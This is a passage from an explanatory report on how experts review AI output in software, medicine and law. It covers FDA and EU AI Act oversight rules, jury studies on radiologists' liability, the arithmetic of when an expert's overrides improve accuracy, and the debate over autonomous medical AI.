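Ahuja writes that only the self-checking version broke the error tolerance, but the difference was small. It exceeded the tolerance in four of 20 combinations, compared with three for the version that only gave sources and confidence, and chance could easily explain the extra one. Ahuja gives no cause. Perhaps the second reading did not make the answers more accurate on average, while the reviewer skipped 56% of the output instead of 51%, so more of the remaining errors fell in the part that nobody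 read.

The study did not test human reviewers, so the percentages leave out errors that a reviewer looks at but misses. They also count elements rather than minutes, and the low-confidence elements may take longest to check. Most of the documents were synthetic and cleaner than real ones, which would make the tools look better than they are.

Ahuja's own checks once missed an error in an answer key, which wrongly treated a client as large enough to fall into a certain category. Two models that answered correctly lost marks, and a third looked perfect because it had made the same mistake as the key. The study's numbers passed every automatic check, and Ahuja discovered the error only because a result looked implausible to him.

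### Who reviews the code?

Programmers usually submit a change as a pull request, which a colleague reviews before it becomes part of the program. AI can now write these changes much faster than it could in early 2025. A trial from that period by the research organisation METR found that experienced open-source developers worked 19% slower with AI tools than without them. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) found a large increase in output at a software company, using data up to April 2026. Better models may explain part of the contrast, but so may the age of the code, since METR's participants worked on mature projects. At the software company, starting to use AI raised output by about 44% in repositories (collections of code) created since 2022 but by only about 12% in older ones, and the smaller increase could be chance.

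In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of pull requests per engineer within a year. The company placed no limits on spending for AI tools. The researchers examined 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 onwards. Monthly output per active developer reached 2.09 times its earlier level, excluding developers who were active for fewer than three months.

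| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
| Share merged into the program | 91% | 85% |

The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level because the company also had more active developers. The number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so the load per reviewer doubled. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved about twice as many without comment.

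For every 100 pull requests before the change, there were about 310 afterwards. The number with a written human comment rose from 39 to about 65, so people reviewed more pull requests in detail. But the number that no person reviewed rose from 11 to about 99.

He and colleagues describe the merge rate as essentially flat, although it fell by six percentage points. The merge rate is a weak measure of quality here because approval had become easier to get. Reversals are more informative, since developers usually revert a change after finding that it causes a problem. Reversals fell slightly as a share of all pull requests. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature.

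The company may therefore have been right to let people review less. If tests and automated reviewers catch most of the faults, a human check of a routine change may not be worth the time. But reversals and early bug fixes mainly reflect faults that show up quickly. They don't reveal code that works today but will be hard to change in two years because nobody at the company has read it.

The size of the gain is uncertain because developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it. When the researchers compared developers with colleagues in the same months, their main estimate was a gain of 46%, not 109%. The doubling of reviewers' load comes from a simple count of pull requests and reviewers, so this uncertainty affects it less. But it was measured at only one company, which was unusually keen on AI.

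Developers also have to check the advice of AI code reviewers. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 89% of the developers surveyed checked whether AI comments on the pull requests they reviewed were valid. A quarter used AI to decide which changes deserved their attention. The Swedish mammography trial used risk scores in a similar way, but a radiologist still read every image. If a developer skips changes that AI has wrongly marked as routine, there is no such safeguard.

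### Where a quick test settles the question

All three fields have a cheap test that is decisive for some errors. They differ in how much of the work it covers.

| Field | Quick test | What it settles | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | Look up the citation | Whether the decision exists | Whether it supports the point, and whether the argument is sound |
| Accounting | Recompute the figure or trace it to its source | Whether the calculation and the data are right | Whether the assumptions are reasonable |
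| Software | Run the code and its tests | Whether the program works in the cases tested | Untested cases, and whether others can maintain the code |

Of the three fields, software is best placed to catch and correct AI errors. Tests can run automatically on every change and check what the code does, and a developer can often reverse a bad change within minutes. Recomputing a figure is just as conclusive, but an accountant's hardest decisions are rarely about arithmetic. Looking up a legal citation checks the least, because it confirms only that the decision exists, not that it says what the lawyer cites it for.

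These tests take so little effort that firms have little reason not to run them every time. As more firms use them, and as AI models invent fewer cases and make fewer arithmetic mistakes, more of the errors that remain will be ones that only careful reading can reveal. A lawyer whose 30 citations all pass the lookup may feel that the brief is safe to file, but will have made an omission error if one of those decisions does not support the argument.

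## Who bears the cost and the blame when checking is left to the expert?

An advisory system leaves someone else to find its mistakes. That person is usually the expert who signs the decision, who often did not choose the system and may get no extra time to check it. The work and the responsibility reach the expert in four steps:

1. A vendor sells its product as advisory and tells users to apply their own judgement to every recommendation.
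2. A regulator accepts the expert's review as a safeguard, and may then ask the vendor for less proof that the advice is correct.
3. An employer buys the system and counts the time it saves, but not the time that checking takes.
4. The expert signs the decision and answers for it to the patient or client, the courts and the licensing body.

The vendor relies on the expert to check the AI's advice because it has never met the patient, and the regulator does so because it can't attend every consultation. Neither pays for the expert's time. The employer decides how much time there is for checking, and expects a qualified professional to speak up when the work is unsafe.

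Suppose a hospital buys a tool that drafts 20 reports a day for each doctor and saves three minutes on each, or an hour in total. If a proper check takes two minutes per report, the tool saves only 20 minutes. A hospital that fills the whole hour with extra patients leaves each doctor 40 minutes short every day. The doctor can work late, rush patients or check less, and the hospital counts none of this when it calculates the time saved.

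There is less direct evidence for the employer's step than for the others. Hudes writes that medical AI is deployed on the assumption that a physician will catch its mistakes. In Texas McCombs' *Guiding Doctors in the Age of AI*, the organisational psychologist Shefali Patil says doctors have no control over which systems the hospital buys and get very little help from administrators in learning when to rely on them. The Melbourne estimate of the time a scribe saved allowed for one quick reading of each draft, which shows how easily an evaluation can leave out most of the checking.

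### The American test for exempt software

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software that helps doctors make decisions. A 2016 law, the 21st Century Cures Act, exempts software that meets all four of these criteria:

1. The developer does not intend it to acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as heart-monitor leads.
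2. The developer intends it to display, analyse or print medical information about a patient, or other medical information such as clinical studies and guidelines.
3. The developer intends it to support or provide recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease or condition.
4. The developer intends it to let the professional independently review the basis for the recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on those recommendations in deciding about a patient.

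The FDA explains how it interprets these criteria in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance issued on 29 January to replace a version from earlier that month. It recommends that developers meet the fourth criterion by naming the intended users and patients, listing the data the software needs, and describing in plain language how they built and tested the algorithm. It also recommends that the output show the relevant facts about the patient, including any missing or unexpected data.

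The guidance discusses automation bias by name, covers both commission and omission errors, and notes that the bias increases when people must act urgently. FDA therefore considers software for critical, time-sensitive decisions to fail the fourth criterion. FDA does not intend to enforce device rules against software that predicts a patient's future risk of heart problems from information such as weight, smoking and blood pressure, but it would regulate the same software if it predicted the risk over the next 24 hours. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the 2022 guidance had placed the limit on time-critical decisions under the third criterion, and FDA still has not explained which decisions count as time-critical.

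The FDA also tolerates software that gives only one recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. One of its examples is software that recommends a specific antibiotic based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. A doctor who wants to check that no other drug would be better has to think of the alternatives without the software's help.

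FDA's fourth criterion concerns whether a doctor could review the advice, with little attention to whether doctors will. In one example, software that lists treatments for kidney failure qualifies partly because the doctor "is expected to have sufficient time and training" to understand the guidelines behind it. The developer can state that expectation, but the hospital sets appointment length. FDA adds that some developers may need to test whether users can review the basis for the advice, but its recommendations for this criterion do not include measuring how often users catch wrong advice.

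AI that reads mammograms or brain scans fails the first criterion, so it remains a device. The FDA requires many such systems to meet safety and effectiveness standards before sale, but a radiologist normally still reads the image and signs the report.

### What Article 14 requires

European law treats the expert's review as one requirement among several. The EU AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems in Article 14, alongside other requirements such as data quality, accuracy and documentation. Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* explains that most AI medical devices, including diagnostic imaging and decision-support software, fall into this category because European device law already requires an outside body to assess them.

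Providers must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider must also supply the system in a way that enables the people overseeing it, as appropriate and proportionate, to do the following:

- understand its capacities and limitations, and monitor it for faults and unexpected performance
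- "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on its output, which the article calls automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation or stop it safely

Awareness of automation bias is a modest aim, because a provider can warn every user about it without showing that any of them catches more errors. The medical students in the prescribing experiment had received a similar warning, yet they followed most of the false alerts. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but it sets no minimum time for a review.

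The Act does require checks by more people for one kind of system, which identifies people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. The user may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the amendments of 27 July 2026 postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in areas such as employment and education, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The amendments also weakened the duty to train staff. Organisations previously had to ensure that staff had sufficient knowledge of AI, but now they must take measures to support it.

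### What the medical boards expect

The Federation of State Medical Boards represents the bodies that license and discipline American doctors. In April 2024 it adopted *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice*, a policy that makes the physician ultimately responsible for using AI and accountable for any harm. Under the policy, a physician should be able to justify either following or departing from the AI's advice. The policy is guidance to the boards, and each state decides how to discipline its own doctors.

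Courts have applied a similar rule to lawyers. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the judge penalised the lawyers and their firm for the invented cases, and the company that made ChatGPT was not a party.

### How mock jurors assign blame

If AI detects a problem and the doctor misses it, people judge the doctor more harshly than if there had been no AI. Michael Bernstein of Brown University and his colleagues showed this in an experiment with more than 1,300 members of the public, published in *NEJM AI* in 2025. Participants read about two patients who were suing a radiologist, one over a missed brain bleed and the other over a missed chest abnormality. The researchers varied whether the radiologist had used AI, whether the AI had found the problem, and whether participants learned how often the AI was wrong.

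The table gives the results for the brain bleed from Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) and Bettelheim's report for the news site Axios, *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (2026).

| What participants read | Share siding with the patient |
|---|---|
| The radiologist had no AI | just over 56% |
| The AI missed the bleed too | 50% |
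| The AI missed it too, and participants knew how often its all-clear results are wrong | about 33% |
| The AI found the bleed | 72.9% |

The radiologist made the same mistake every time, but a correct flag from the AI raised the share of people who sided with the patient by about 17 percentage points. In the chest case, where the patient had lung cancer, 78.7% sided with the patient if the AI had found the cancer. Bettelheim reports that fewer people ruled against the radiologist when they knew the AI's error rate. Bernstein suspects that people who don't know the error rate assume AI gets everything right.

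The same group then tested whether the radiologist's workflow would change the verdict. For *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, they asked 282 people to judge a radiologist who had overruled an AI system's correct warning of a brain bleed. The patient then received a clot-dissolving drug and suffered irreversible brain damage. About half of the participants read that the radiologist had looked at the scan once with the AI's result. The others read that the radiologist had looked first without the AI and then again with it.

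Of the 142 participants told that the radiologist read the scan once, 106 (nearly 75%) found a breach of the duty of care, compared with 74 of the 140 (53%) told that the radiologist read it twice. The radiologist missed the bleed both times, so the second reading didn't help the patient and participants were giving credit for the effort. They may also have been influenced by the radiologist forming an independent opinion before seeing the AI's result. The experiment can't separate these explanations because it had no group in which the radiologist read the scan twice with AI.

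These participants each read a short summary and gave an opinion, whereas a real jury hears expert witnesses and deliberates. Many claims also settle without a trial. Bettelheim notes that there are few legal precedents for malpractice claims involving AI, so the studies are better evidence of how people think about such cases than of how courts will decide them. The studies also cover only cases where the radiologist missed something, not those where a doctor follows a false alarm and harms a patient with unnecessary treatment.

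### When following the advice causes harm

*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) compared doctors who accepted AI advice with doctors who rejected it. The study repeated an American experiment from *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) and added German participants. The researchers also recruited physicians from four academic hospitals in Germany, because courts there usually appoint independent medical experts, whose opinion is often decisive.

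Participants read about a woman with ovarian cancer whose doctor consulted the hospital's AI system about her chemotherapy. The AI recommended either the standard dose or a non-standard one, and the doctor either accepted the advice or chose the other dose. The treatment harmed her in every version. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision. The table groups the average ratings by the dose she received.

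| Dose the doctor gave | Did the AI recommend it? | US adults | German adults | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Yes | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard | No | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Non-standard | Yes | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Non-standard | No | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

(The article prints the German physicians' 6.07 as 60.07, which is impossible on a seven-point scale.)

All three groups rated both the standard and the non-standard dose as more reasonable when the AI had recommended it. But the difference could easily be due to chance for German physicians rating the standard dose and for German adults rating the non-standard one. Doctors who accepted non-standard advice got about the same ratings as doctors who rejected it, although legal scholars, including Nicholson Price of the University of Michigan, had worried that the law would discourage doctors from following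 such advice.

All the differences were under one point, and every average was above the middle of the scale, so participants tended to find even the least popular decision reasonable. The researchers excluded 36% to 48% of each group for failing attention checks or not finishing the survey, so the remaining participants may have been more careful readers than the average juror.

### What these judgements reward

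Together, the experiments suggest that a doctor who thinks mainly about lawsuits should rarely overrule an AI warning. If the doctor rejects a correct warning, people are likely to blame the doctor. If the doctor accepts a false one and orders another scan, the patient has to spend time on it and worry about the result, and someone else usually pays for it. Bernstein expects this to encourage defensive medicine, in which doctors order tests mainly to protect themselves.

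In the earlier example, the system flagged 116 patients, but only 18 had the disease. A doctor who ordered a further test for every flagged patient would test 98 people without the disease. If the doctor could rule it out for half of those 98 by reading their records carefully, 49 people would avoid a test, but the doctor would take a legal risk with each of them.

The incentive is different when the AI gives no warning. Participants were no harsher on a radiologist who missed the bleed when the AI also missed it than on one who had no AI, and they were much more lenient if they knew how often the AI's all-clear results were wrong. A radiologist therefore gains little legal protection by searching carefully after the AI has found nothing, even though these are the cases where omission errors happen.

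Reading a scan twice, first without AI and then with it, protects the radiologist whether or not they agree with the AI. In an interview with AJMC (2026), a journal on managed care, Bernstein called this a trade-off because reading twice takes longer but reduces liability if the radiologist misses something. If a radiologist reads 40 scans a day and the reading without AI adds three minutes to each, the extra work takes two hours a day. The radiologist benefits from the legal protection, but the employer decides whether there is time for the extra reading.

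### The objection that experts lack control

Critics of this arrangement argue that experts are responsible for systems they can't control. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In Elish's comparison, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame for an accident, which protects the technology's reputation. Naito (2026) uses the idea in *Flow-by-Flow* to criticise oversight rules that assume reviewers can scrutinise everything they approve.

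Lawton and colleagues (2024) apply a similar argument to legal claims in *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence*. They describe a doctor whose role shrinks to a quick "sense check" of the AI's recommendation. The doctor remains legally liable for the result without understanding how the system reached its recommendation. They also fear that doctors will have less opportunity to discuss what the patient wants, which AI does not do well.

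Patil, Christopher Myers and Yemeng-Lu Myers worry more about what this does to the doctor. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Rx* quotes them describing "an immense, almost superhuman, burden on physicians". Doctors have to avoid both trusting wrong advice and rejecting right advice, often without knowing why the system gave it. They cite research in which people consistently considered physicians more liable than hospitals, AI vendors or regulators. They predict that the pressure will increase burnout and make doctors second-guess themselves, which could cause new errors. Patil says they extrapolated this prediction from research on other workers, so it still needs testing on doctors who use AI.

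The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* summarises Price's objection that clinicians' checks on AI often don't work. Regulators and hospitals give clinicians what he calls a corrective role, in which they catch errors, adjust for the particular situation and identify bias, but he argues that most lack the time or expertise for this. One algorithm learned to detect pneumonia partly from features of the hospital where its developers trained it, and it failed at other hospitals. A doctor looking at one X-ray at a time would be unlikely to notice this fault.

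Price's objection is the most serious for regulators because it would apply even if society treated doctors fairly. If a hospital paid its doctors generously for taking the blame, patients would still be at risk from errors the doctors could not detect.

### The case for holding the expert responsible

The main argument for the present rule is that the expert can often prevent the harm at the lowest cost. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi called the party in this position the "cheapest cost avoider", and argued that making that party pay for accidents gives it a reason to prevent them. For example, a doctor can take a few seconds to ask whether a patient is pregnant, while the vendor of the prescribing software can't ask and may never learn that the patient's record was out of date.

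Responsibility can also motivate people to check. If a doctor could never be liable for following AI advice, skipping the check would save time at no personal legal risk. The aviation experiments give this argument limited support, since holding participants accountable made a clear difference only to students.

A patient can identify the doctor more easily than the company that trained the model. Doctors also usually have insurance or an employer that covers claims, so a single error need not ruin them. But insurance doesn't pay for the time spent preventing injuries, and it doesn't protect a doctor's reputation or licence.

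Whether the expert is the cheapest person to prevent an error depends on the error.

| Error | Who can find it most cheaply | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The record omits a patient's pregnancy | The doctor | One question settles it |
| The system works badly with the hospital's scanners | The hospital | It can compare results across many patients |
| The model learned from misleading data | The vendor or regulator | They can test it at several hospitals |
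| A standard summary misstates a guideline | One reviewer, before anyone uses it | Every reader would otherwise have to check the same sentence |

The argument from cheap prevention therefore supports making doctors responsible for the first kind of error, but not for all four.

### Making vendors liable

In November 2026, the American Medical Association called for laws to shield clinicians from liability when AI products harm patients. Bettelheim reports that the association also wants AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance data. The association represents doctors, so it has an interest in shifting liability to others. But a vendor can fix a fault for all its customers with one update, and performance data would help hospitals estimate how often the advice is wrong. The jury experiments suggest that such data could also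 make jurors less harsh toward doctors.

Vendors would probably pass the cost of injury claims on to hospitals. Suppose wrong advice leads to one injury in every 100,000 uses, and the average claim is $500,000. The vendor would need to charge about $5 more per use to cover the claims. Six minutes of checking by a doctor who costs $120 an hour would cost $12. In this invented example, compensating injured patients costs less than checking every recommendation, even though patients would prefer that the injuries be prevented.

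Shielding doctors completely from liability would also weaken their reason to catch errors that only a doctor can see. Vendors might add more warnings to protect themselves, and doctors already override many of the alerts they get. Dividing liability according to who could have prevented the error would avoid some of these problems, but courts would first have to establish what went wrong inside the system. A new EU product liability law treats software as a product and makes claims against vendors easier. It covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026.

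### Testing at each hospital

A hospital can test a system on its own past cases before its doctors rely on it. This would reveal some faults that vary between hospitals, like the one in the pneumonia algorithm, so individual doctors wouldn't have to discover them.

Price warns that smaller and poorly funded hospitals lack the staff and equipment for such tests and may leave the work to their clinicians. Accurate systems also need large tests because they make few errors. If a system is wrong in 0.5% of cases, a test on 1,000 patients would contain only about five errors, too few to show whether it performs worse for groups such as older women or patients with kidney disease. Hospitals could pool their results, but a pooled average might hide a problem at one of them.

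### Paying for the time

An employer could instead include the check in the working day. Naito gives a simple condition for this:

number of items × time to review each one ≤ reviewers' available time

Suppose a department gets 120 AI-drafted reports a day and each takes five minutes to review properly, so reviewing them all takes ten hours. If the reviewers have only six hours between them, they can check 72 reports properly or spend three minutes on each of the 120. Requiring someone to sign every report still leaves the department four hours short.

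Naito cites evidence from patent offices that less time leads to weaker review. When a promotion gives examiners fewer hours per application, they search less and grant more patents, and those patents are less likely to be valid. The promoted examiners are still responsible for their decisions and have more experience than before, but neither makes up for the lost time.

Adding reviewers may help only temporarily where anyone can submit AI-generated work, as in patent offices and courts. In Naito's theoretical model, if reviewing work grows by 30% a year and capacity is otherwise fixed, doubling capacity delays overload by only 2.6 years. Naito excludes diagnosis by a fixed medical staff because the hospital controls the number of cases. Paid review time is therefore more practical in hospitals than in courts.

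Paying for the time spent checking would also show the employer what checking costs. In the example at the start of this section, the hospital would see a saving of 20 minutes a day instead of an hour, and might decide that the tool isn't worth its price. But time does not guarantee a good check, as the life-support experiment showed.

### One check for many users

When many people use the same material, one expert can check it for all of them. Dang and Nguyen (2026), in *Verified, not generated*, studied this in a first-year economics course at a British university. A lecturer used Google's NotebookLM to produce podcasts, study guides, and questions and answers for half of the course. A named graduate teaching assistant compared everything with the course documents and rewrote the instructions or regenerated sections where the output was vague or did not fit the course. Students then received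 the materials labelled "AI-generated and academically verified".

Dang and Nguyen compared marks in the two halves of the course with marks from the previous year, when neither half had such materials. Access was associated with a gain of 2.34 marks out of 50, and about three quarters of the gain came from the weakest fifth of results. Dang and Nguyen argue that weaker students benefit most from a central check because they have the least knowledge for judging AI output themselves. In interviews and feedback from 36 students, the label seemed to encourage them to use the materials without stopping them from checking the content themselves.

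The study doesn't show that the checking caused the gain, because no group received the same materials unchecked. Any free study guide might have helped weaker students. They may also have moved revision time from the other half of the course. But the checking could clearly have saved effort. If the assistant had spent ten hours on it, that would have been about seven minutes for each of the 85 students, and most students could not have checked a term's materials in that time.

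A hospital could use the same method for patient leaflets, guideline summaries and standard answers to common questions. A named reviewer would need paid time and the authority to reject drafts, since any error they missed would reach every user. Recommendations for individual patients are harder to check centrally because they do not exist until a doctor asks for them. For these, Price proposes that regulators evaluate how a system performs with minimal oversight by clinicians, much as aviation authorities certify collision warnings in advance. Experts would then audit random samples of its output. Doctors would still have to check the facts about each patient, but they would no longer be the main defence against faults in the system.

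## Does an expert's check still help when the system is the more accurate of the two?

On a yes-or-no task, such as deciding whether a scan shows a blood clot, an expert who overrides a system's advice corrects an error if the system was wrong and adds one if it was right. Suppose a system is right in 950 of 1,000 cases and the expert overrides it in 80. If the system was wrong in 30 of those 80 cases, the expert corrects 30 errors and adds 50. Accuracy falls from 95% to 93%, even though the expert caught 60% of the system's 50 errors.

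The general rule is

change in accuracy = p·d − (1 − p)·f

As before, p is the chance that the advice is wrong. The expert overrides a share d of the wrong recommendations and a share f of the right ones. The expert in the example overrode only one in 19 right recommendations, but there were 19 right recommendations for every wrong one. To break even, the expert could have overridden at most 30 right recommendations, about 3% of them.

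When two parties disagree on a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is right, so the more accurate party is right in more than half of their disagreements. An expert who is less accurate than the system and overrides it whenever they disagree will therefore make the results less accurate overall. The check helps only if the expert can tell when to override the system. Helping is harder when there are more than two possible answers, because an expert who overrides wrong advice may replace it with another wrong answer.

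### Adding a person to a better system

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, an AI system alone, and the two together. The table gives Hedges' g, which expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations.

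| Comparison | Hedges' g |
|---|---|
| People with AI, against people alone | +0.64 |
| People with AI, against the better of the two alone | −0.23 |
| The same, where people were better than the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI was better than people | −0.54 |

AI advice usually helped people, but when the AI system was better than the person, letting the person make the final decision usually made the results worse. People made the final decision in more than 95% of the human-AI combinations.

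Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust their own opinion. They illustrate this with two tasks from a single research team. When the task was to spot fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and people with the AI 69%. When the task was to classify pictures of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and people with the AI 90%.

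Explanations, confidence scores and the type of participant made no significant difference to the results. The losses came from tasks in which people chose between fixed options. In tasks such as writing, people and AI together did slightly better than either alone, though chance could explain that gain.

Many of the experiments used online workers, and results varied widely between experiments. Part of the average loss may also be an artefact, because using the better of two noisy scores as the standard sets it slightly too high. This effect is largest where people and AI were about equally good, so it does little to explain the large loss where the AI was clearly better.

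### Radiologists and a system better than most of them

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, ran a more direct test in which 227 professional radiologists judged chest X-rays from a set of 324 patients. Some readings came with the patient's clinical history, some with an AI system's estimate of the probability of disease, some with both and some with neither. Five experienced chest radiologists supplied the reference answers.

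The AI's AUC was 0.85, higher than that of 78% of the radiologists. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with a disease gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Yet seeing the AI's estimates did not make the radiologists more accurate on average, and it slowed them by 4%, or about seven seconds per patient. Seeing the clinical history did make them more accurate.

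The radiologists' estimates moved towards the AI's, but the benefits and harms of its advice cancelled out. The AI helped them when they were unsure, or when it was confident that a disease was absent. It made them worse when it was unsure, or when they had already been confident that the disease was absent.

Agarwal and colleagues attribute the harm to two mistakes in combining opinions. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight compared with their own view. They also treated the two opinions as independent, although both came partly from the same X-ray. If a shadow on the image misleads both the AI and the radiologist, their agreement looks like confirmation but adds very little evidence. The first mistake is the opposite of automation bias, but it does not contradict the experiments with planted errors, because a radiologist can give a good system too little weight overall and still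 follow it too often when it is wrong.

Weighting both opinions correctly gave an AUC of 0.88, so the radiologists' opinions contained information that the AI's did not. Agarwal and colleagues found that, because the radiologists could not combine the two well, the best arrangement sends most cases to either a radiologist or the AI alone, and few to a radiologist with AI. If radiologists learned to combine the opinions correctly, many more cases would go to a radiologist with AI. The AI in this experiment used only the image, and a newer system that also used the clinical history might leave the radiologist less to add.

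### Physicians with GPT-4, and GPT-4 alone

Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 physicians an hour to work through up to six written cases. All could use their normal reference sources, and half could also use GPT-4. Graders gave points for plausible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each one, the final diagnosis and the next steps. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

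The researchers refined their instructions to GPT-4 for its solo attempts, while the physicians wrote their own, so the gap partly reflects skill in using the model. Physicians may also have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression. Sánchez points out that the trial tested neither explanation.

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, 2026) tried to close the gap by changing how physicians and the AI worked together. They used the same cases and scoring with 70 physicians and a version of GPT-4 given special instructions. The physician and the AI each analysed the case, and then the AI listed where they agreed and disagreed and criticised each diagnosis.

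| Who worked on the case | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians with normal resources | 75% |
| Physicians who answered first, then saw the AI's analysis | 82% |
| Physicians who saw the AI's analysis first | 85% |
| The AI alone | 87% |

The AI's lead over the physicians who used it could be due to chance, so better design seems to remove most of the loss, but the physicians showed no sign of improving on the AI. The 75% comes from the answers one group gave before seeing the AI's analysis, so some of that group's gain may have come from looking at the case twice. After seeing the analysis, the group's scores for diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

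The physicians also influenced the AI, which makes it a weaker second opinion when it has already read their answers. In a sample of 58 cases, Everett and colleagues found that the AI's supposedly independent analysis contained all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of the cases where the physician had answered first, and in 3% of those where the AI had answered first.

### Overrides in a working hospital system

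In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists across more than 100,000 scans as a hospital system introduced AI that detects pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. Radiologists agreed with 84% of the AI's positive results and 97% of its negative ones.

Radiologists at first rejected 30% of the system's positive results, but by the second year they rejected only 12%. Those rejections improved accuracy only if more than half of the rejected results were false alarms. We can't tell from the agreement rates whether they were, so the fall could mean that radiologists had learned to recognise good advice or that they had stopped questioning it. Some radiologists rejected half of the positive results and others almost none, and both habits are unlikely to have been right for the same system. Patient mortality did not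 change, but it is an imprecise measure of errors on individual scans.

### The argument for autonomous AI

In August 2026 *JAMA* published an essay by Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla, *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* They argue that once AI alone is consistently better than doctors alone, it is also better than doctors who use AI, so keeping a doctor to correct it will probably make care worse. They think medicine is close to that point in five tasks: gathering information from patients, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment that follows guidelines, and managing chronic disease. They expect AI to be ready to do some medical work without a doctor by 2030.

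Emanuel argued in an interview with Southwick (2026), *Ezekiel Emanuel*, that if AI is right 99.9% of the time, a doctor's correction becomes more likely to introduce a mistake than to remove one. The arithmetic supports him, since such a system makes ten errors in 10,000 cases. A doctor who caught six of them would improve the result only if they overrode fewer than six of the 9,990 correct recommendations.

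But the argument depends on AI reaching that level in real practice. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) describes some of the essay's evidence. OpenAI's o3 ranked the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, compared with 15.9% for 20 physicians who reviewed 302 of them. A Microsoft system solved about four times as many difficult cases as physicians, but the physicians had no colleagues, textbooks or internet access. In a 2023 randomised trial, patients with type 2 diabetes who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI reached the right dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days under standard care.

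The essay also cites Vaccaro and colleagues, and a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies in which doctors with AI did no better than AI alone. Vinod Khosla has invested in OpenAI and in Curai Health, an online care provider that Neal Khosla runs, so two of the four authors have a financial interest in the outcome they predict.

### The replies

The oncologist Vinay Prasad accepts that doctors could make AI's decisions worse by overriding them, but sees little value in arguing over predictions. The cardiologist Eric Topol wrote that the claim "remains unproven" because the studies did not take place in real-world medicine. Emanuel and his co-authors concede that most of their evidence comes from simulations, and say that the lack of rules on liability and payment discourages real trials.

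Before a physician sees a test case, somebody has usually talked to the patient, chosen the relevant facts and removed the contradictions. For this reason, Goh and colleagues warned in 2024 that their trial did not justify using AI without a doctor. A reader commenting on Prasad's article adds that if the case is already accurate, the physician has nothing to correct, so the experiment leaves out one of the most useful things a physician does. The commenter describes a real record that listed a patient as both pregnant and due for prostate cancer screening, a contradiction that a doctor in the room would notice at once. If the commenter is right, experiments with written cases underestimate d, and doctors catch more errors in practice than the trials suggest.

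In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, Ranji doubts that better scores mean better health. He cites a randomised trial in Kenyan primary care clinics, where AI advice improved how clinicians documented diagnoses and treatment plans but did not reduce the number of failed treatments. The trial tested clinicians with AI, so it provides little evidence about AI alone, but it is a reason to measure patients' outcomes before removing the clinician.

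Scoring rules can also make AI look better than it is. In *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, allenlimd criticises a 2026 study of OpenAI's o1 model for using a 22-item scoring guide with no penalty for unnecessary tests. An answer that lists everything scores well on such a guide, but a short, well-judged one can't.

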